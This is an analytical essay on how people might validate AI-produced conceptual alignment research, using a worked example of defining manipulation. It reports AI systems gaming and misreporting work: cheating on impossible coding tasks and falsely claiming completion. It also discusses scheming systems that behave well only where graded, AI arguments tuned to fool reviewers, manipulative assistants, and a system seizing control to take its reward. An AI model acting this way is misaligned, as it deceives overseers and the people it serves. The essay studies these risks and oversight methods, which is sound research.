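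Using Cooper's ratings to look for shared mistakes would raise the same problem, though it would be less serious for critiques that several people had discussed at length. There is already a small sign that models share mistakes about arguments. While building the dataset, Cooper and colleagues looked for AI-written critiques that their best AI judges had rated highly, and found that some were bad.

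## Which of these routes could validate conceptual alignment work done by AI?

A leading proposal for aligning very powerful AI systems is to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research. Much of their work would be experiments that people can repeat, but some would be definitions, lists of dangers, and arguments that a new system is safe. People would have to decide whether to rely on these without a decisive check.

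### Start with what people can check

Carlsmith thinks developers should automate checkable research first. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to see whether a number goes up, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret results, but they can run another experiment when they disagree. In conceptual research, they can do little except think and argue, and he considers their record of evaluating research this way much weaker.

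Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science. If AI systems could do that part as well as the best human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. Researchers can train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well at difficulty 3. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects the same approach to help with philosophy, along with tools for looking inside a model to see how it reaches its answers.

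He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they can't test. He expects such advances to matter for building safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but by then AI systems could do most of the thinking. The plan is much riskier if the systems are *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who use them, because they could behave well on the problems people can grade and badly on the others.

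One reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress too. For example, some sources give about 1 millisecond as the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and others give about 10. The reader thought the shorter figure was actually the time the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments wouldn't expose the mistake, because each gives the same result every time. Somebody has to realise that one of them doesn't measure what people thought it did.

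Carlsmith replied that this isn't conceptual research in his sense, because if an AI system suggested the explanation, people could plausibly test it. It seems, then, that we could train AI systems to have good ideas by rewarding the ideas that pass a test. But the reader pointed out that we can only test ideas the system gives us. If we ask whether a paper is missing a key idea, we can usually check an idea the system names, but we can't check an answer that nothing is missing.

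Carlsmith answered that other fields have the same problem. A company that asks an AI system for a more efficient model design can test the design it gets, but can't tell whether the system overlooked a better one. This is true, but the company still has a design that works, whereas someone who relies on a list of the ways an AI system could escape human control needs the list to be complete. So rewarding ideas that pass tests could produce AI systems that are good at finding faults in safety arguments, as Church found the fault in Ayer's definition, but people still wouldn't know whether any faults remained.

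### Research that is wrong but looks right

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect problems with automated alignment research even if the AIs doing it aren't scheming (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps researchers estimate the probability that the next one isn't scheming. They worry that people could become confident in a wrong estimate even though every system was doing what its training had taught it to do.

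Part of the problem is that training rewards AI systems for work that reviewers approve of. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes of a kind reviewers always catch and 10 of a kind they never catch. If training removes the first kind, the work gets much better, but reviewers can't see any of the remaining mistakes, so they would find nothing wrong whether or not the conclusion was safe to rely on.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. And AI systems could write so much that reviewers have to hurry.

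Current models do produce work that is worse than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are easy to catch now, so these figures are weak evidence about how many errors reviewers miss. Human researchers also write to please referees. It is plausible that AI systems will be worse in this respect, but nobody has measured by how much.

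People can also go wrong by combining good evidence badly. Take ten papers, each of which suggests that a new system isn't scheming. Here are some invented numbers:

- Before reading the papers, we think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming.
- If it isn't scheming, every paper will come out in its favour.
- If it is scheming, each paper has a 50% chance of coming out in its favour anyway.

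If all ten papers favour the system and are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten papers would favour the system whether or not it is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

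Scientists have often recovered from errors of judgment because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this. If a mistaken estimate leads a company to release a dangerous system, people might discover the mistake too late to correct it.

### Will philosophy fall behind?

Wei Dai, who compared philosophy to a debate with no last turn, worries that AI systems will be much worse at philosophy than at other things. In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether their philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai, who calls his outlook pessimistic, fears that people will get powerful new technologies before they have the wisdom to handle them, and that AI systems will become good at persuading people of bad philosophical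 arguments.

There is good reason to expect a lag. A company can eventually tell whether its models have become more capable by whether customers pay for them, and it can try another method if one fails. It has no comparable way to tell whether a definition is right. When a reader made a similar point about alignment research as a whole, Carlsmith agreed that research on making AI more capable might well be inherently easier to automate.

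An AI system that had learned to write like a good philosopher could be wrong without anyone noticing, because bad philosophy is harder to recognise than bad arithmetic. People might therefore rely on AI systems that are bad at philosophy, even though they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He observes that evolution never selected humans for philosophical ability, but they could do some philosophy once they became generally intelligent, so the same might happen with AI. He admits that it might not, because a system could become perfectly consistent while reasoning from the wrong starting points.

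### An invented example: defining manipulation

Suppose that developers want to train assistants not to manipulate people, and ask an AI system for an exact definition of manipulation. Developers may really need such a definition. Carlsmith thinks that if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating people, this would plausibly be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future. Brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but he points out that many other cases, such as emotional rhetoric, are less clear.

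The AI system considers a person deciding how likely some claim is to be true. Let p be the probability she gives it before the assistant speaks to her, q the probability she gives it afterwards, and t the probability she would give it if she knew everything the assistant knows. The system proposes that the assistant manipulated her exactly when

|q − t| > |p − t|

Under this definition, manipulation moves people further from the informed view. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a used car has a serious fault, and the dealer's assistant has evidence that makes it 90%. If the assistant talks her down to 20%, the gap between her view and the informed one grows from 40 points to 70, so this is manipulation.

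The system adds that it gave the question to four copies of itself, which worked separately and reached equivalent definitions. One copy proposed the definition above. The others said that an assistant manipulates someone exactly when, judged by the assistant's own information:

- it raises the average penalty she would get under a standard rule for scoring forecasts, which charges (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false
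- it lowers her average profit if someone offers her, at a random price between £0 and £1, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, and she buys it whenever the price is below £q
- it increases the correction that an honest expert would have to make to her estimate

The last restates the original definition, but the other two take some algebra. The average penalty is t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q², which equals (q − t)² + t(1 − t). The average profit is tq − q²/2, which equals t²/2 − (q − t)²/2. Since t is fixed, the penalty rises and the profit falls exactly when q moves further from t. The developers can confirm that the four definitions are equivalent, but they still need to know whether any of them is right.

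### Agreement among independent definitions

Copies of one model share the same training and habits of thought, so their agreement mostly shows that the answer wasn't a fluke of a single attempt. In the earlier calculation about copying, even a small chance of a common source weakened the evidence, and copies of one model certainly have a common source.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several different models and trusting them where they agree. This would be better than using copies of one model, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

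The four definitions of manipulation also share the assumption that manipulating someone makes their beliefs less accurate, and none of the algebra tests that assumption. Kreisel's question about systematic error applies here, as it did to the definitions of computability.

The developers could get better evidence by varying the attempts more. They could ask one system to start from court cases about people who were pressured into changing their wills, and another from what victims of fraud say once they learn the truth. They could forbid a third from mentioning accuracy at all. A person who hadn't seen any of the answers should also write a definition. If the definitions still turned out to be equivalent, the developers would have some reason to be impressed.

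### Derivation from accepted premises

A proof would help if people were nearly certain of its premises, as they are of Kreisel's premises about validity. AI systems are well suited to part of the work a proof requires. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would turn arguments into formal logic, work out their consequences, and expose premises that use a word in two senses. For example, manipulation is wrong and osteopaths manipulate people's joints, but it doesn't follow that osteopaths do wrong.

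The AI system could derive its definition from two premises:

1. To manipulate someone is to damage their thinking.
2. To damage someone's thinking is to make their beliefs less accurate.

The definition follows if we measure accuracy by distance from the informed view. Someone reading quickly might accept both premises. But the assumption that all four copies made is now written down as the second premise, so a critic can see it and ask whether a person's thinking might suffer in some other way.

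The developers could also try a squeezing argument. Lying to someone to get them to do what they would otherwise refuse is clearly manipulation, and every case of manipulation influences what someone believes, wants or does. But flattery and emotional rhetoric meet only the second condition, and they are among the cases the developers wanted the definition to settle.

An AI system could also mislead people by trying many arguments. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept a bad set of premises 1% of the time. A philosopher who shows them one bad argument will probably fail to convince them. If an AI system tries 300 bad arguments, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Someone who saw only the successful argument would not know how many had failed. The reviewers could protect themselves by asking for a record of every attempt,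 and by judging premises before they learn what they are supposed to prove.

Researchers hope AI systems can help people check arguments too difficult to check alone, an approach called *scalable oversight*. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim and a person judges the step that decides the debate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the person may still have to judge something difficult, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Splitting up an argument helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

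### Survival of counterexamples

Kleene's failure to refute Church's thesis was good evidence for the thesis because he was capable of finding a counterexample and tried an obvious general method. AI systems could search far more cases than Kleene did, but it is hard to know whether they are good at finding the cases that matter, and whether anyone can recognise a counterexample when they produce it.

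The proposed definition of manipulation has an easy counterexample. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that her boiler is dangerous, and the assistant has evidence that makes it 90%. Instead of showing her the evidence, the assistant invents a story about a neighbour's family who died in their sleep, and she becomes 85% sure. The gap between her estimate and the informed one has shrunk from 40 points to 5, so the assistant didn't manipulate her according to the definition, though most people would surely say it did.

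The definition is also too broad. If Anna mishears an honest explanation and becomes less worried about the boiler, she ends up further from the informed view, but nobody has manipulated her. Since the four definitions are equivalent, each of these cases refutes all of them.

The AI system could add that lying also counts as manipulation. A critic could then describe an assistant that frightens Anna with true stories, and the system could add another clause. The definition might become a long list of special cases, as happened when language models played the Counterexample Game.

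The system that describes the cases could also manipulate the people who judge them. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that knows people's answers to a question will depend on how it words the question. To ask fairly, it would already need to know which ways of asking are manipulative. The developers could have several people describe each case in their own words, and rely only on judgments that stay the same across the descriptions.

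When nobody can find any more counterexamples, we can estimate how many kinds are left using the method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of counterexample and another finds 15, with 10 in common. If they searched independently, there should be about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 kinds in total. The teams have found 25, so about five remain. But if both teams tend to look in the same places, as two copies of a model would be especially likely to do, they will find more of the same kinds and underestimate how many they missed.

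Another way to test a search is to hide some errors and see how many it finds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team look for them with AI help. A search that misses most of the planted errors is no good, but even one that finds them all could miss kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

### Success in use

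Mathematicians kept uniform convergence and the axiom of choice partly because they proved useful. The developers could likewise train an assistant with the proposed definition and see whether people are better off.

But people often don't know that someone has manipulated them, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence. A better test would be to tell people afterwards exactly how the assistant persuaded them and ask whether they minded. If the definition is right, Anna has nothing to complain about, so it would count against the definition if she were furious about the invented family. Experiments like this can't settle what manipulation is, since people sometimes resent fair criticism too, but they let ordinary research answer part of the question.

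Training could also make the definition less reliable. An assistant rewarded for persuading people, and penalised for whatever the definition counts as manipulation, has an incentive to use tactics the definition misses, such as frightening people into true beliefs. Carlsmith thinks a definition can be imperfect as long as it withstands the pressure AI systems actually put on it. An assistant that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour may put less pressure on the concept than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

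Another of Carlsmith's readers argued that people can evaluate most work by waiting. For example, we could give an AI system $100,000 and promise to reward it if it turns the money into $1 billion. Before rewarding it, we would spend a year checking whether it broke any laws, which wouldn't require understanding its business strategy. But this doesn't work for the alignment failure people fear most, because a system that had seized control could take the reward for itself.

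Success in use is therefore most helpful for weaker systems, whose mistakes people can survive. An assistant that manipulates a few hundred volunteers in a supervised trial does limited harm, and the developers can change the definition and try again. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods which work on weak systems may fail on systems more capable than people, so even a long run of successful trials would leave some doubt about those systems.

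### Transfer from checkable questions

A person who is often right about things we can check seems more trustworthy about things we can't. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed choosing AI systems in this way. Bentham's Bulldog, who calls this arguably the most promising plan, describes it as follows:

1. Train several AI systems to reason differently. For example, some could give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles.
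2. Test them on questions with answers people can check, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the most successful systems the philosophical questions.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that people can make progress on questions where experts now disagree. He pointed out that some people forecast events measurably better than others. He also stressed that people would need ways to test AI advice before relying on it. For example, they would have good reason to be suspicious if ChatGPT recommended a regulation that suited OpenAI.

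One objection is that good reasoning about philosophy may differ from good reasoning about physics, as Bentham's Bulldog admits. Finding simple theories that fit the data may be enough in science, but in ethics a person may also need to start with the right intuitions.

Two ways of reasoning can also agree on everything we check and disagree about the rest. If we put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. For one to five points, the largest possible numbers of regions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For six points it is 31, not the 32 we would predict if we assumed that the number always doubles. We know this because we can count the regions. If we could only count them for up to five points, those results would not tell us whether to believe someone who said 31 or someone who said 32.

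In a discussion on Forethought's website, a reader suggested looking for relevant differences between checkable and uncheckable questions and adjusting for them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that we could also test AI systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this was better but still not enough, because we should also ask whether a system's principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves. To decide which philosophical answers to use as a test, we already need some idea of how to do philosophy.

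Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with training. Suppose we want an AI system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. We can't reliably judge such experiments, so we train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because we can check its predictions. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the system may learn only to predict the results of bad tests, and we would have to judge its experiments to find out.

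The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Long reasoning made models better at mathematics, but it didn't consistently help the older models in Cooper's tests judge critiques.

Manipulation may be an especially bad subject for Shulman's proposal. A system with an excellent record might predict which stories would frighten Anna and what she would do next, but we couldn't tell from those predictions whether frightening her was manipulation. Carlsmith suspects there is sometimes no objectively correct way to extend an ethical concept to new cases, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse after careful thought. Systems chosen for their success in physics wouldn't necessarily extend our concepts as we would.

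### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an *escalating ladder* of judges. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well the systems reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better than the philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

This works only if judges can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher than to write as well as he did. A reader on Forethought's website replied that this isn't at all obvious. Philosophers may recognise Parfit's quality partly because they have had decades to read him and his critics. They also still disagree about many of his conclusions.

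Even if judges can usually recognise better work, mistakes could accumulate. If each generation independently has a 5% chance of promoting a system that only looks better, the probability that ten generations all avoid this mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The real figure could be lower, because one bad choice makes the next judge less reliable. AI judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves, so every later judge could miss a mistake that the first one missed.

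Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that the best Kantian and the best utilitarian reason equally well. If so, AI systems could keep improving without ever agreeing about ethics. A ladder that started with judges who found Anna's treatment acceptable might produce brilliant defences of it.

Researchers could test the ladder on a subject where experts already know the answers. People who know little about contract law, for example, could grade slightly better AI systems, and the process could continue for several generations. Experts in contract law could then judge the systems at the top. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks of this kind, which are easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else. Failure would leave little reason to trust the ladder in philosophy, though success would not guarantee that it works as well where nobody is an expert.

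| Route | What AI systems can add | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Many definitions, with proofs that they are equivalent | Whether the attempts share a mistake |
| Derivation | Proofs that a computer can check | Whether the premises are true |
| Counterexamples | A much wider search | Which cases count, and what the search missed |
| Success in use | Cheap, repeated trials of weak systems | Whether success will continue with stronger ones |
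| Transfer | A long record on checkable questions | Whether the same reasoning works on the others |

### How long would it take?

Logicians took about twelve years to agree on the Church–Turing thesis. The error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, and Seidel found what was wrong with Cauchy's sum theorem 26 years after Cauchy published it. AI developers may not want to wait this long. Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because AI systems may soon improve one another too quickly for human researchers to keep up.

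Some of those years were wasted, since a thousand AI systems assigned to look for mistakes might find a gap like Kempe's in an afternoon. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks philosophy could progress faster than science once AI systems do most of the work, because philosophers rarely have to wait for experiments.

But some of the delay was useful. Thinking harder about the λ-calculus might not have convinced Gödel, because he needed a different argument, which came only with Turing. Running more copies of a model for longer would not necessarily produce one that approached the problem as differently as Turing did.

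Human judges would also need time. An AI system might produce an argument like Turing's in a minute, but its acceptance would be good evidence only if it came from independent and sceptical readers like Gödel. If developers replaced such readers with another AI system to save time, they would face the same problem again, because they would need a reason to trust that system's judgment.

Carlsmith thinks some philosophical questions can wait until people have better AI systems to help with them. How to govern settlements in space might be one, provided that nobody makes an irreversible decision first. What counts as manipulation is a more urgent question, because the AI systems that people ask for help may already be able to manipulate them. But developers don't need a complete definition to forbid clear cases, such as an assistant making up a neighbour's death to influence a user.
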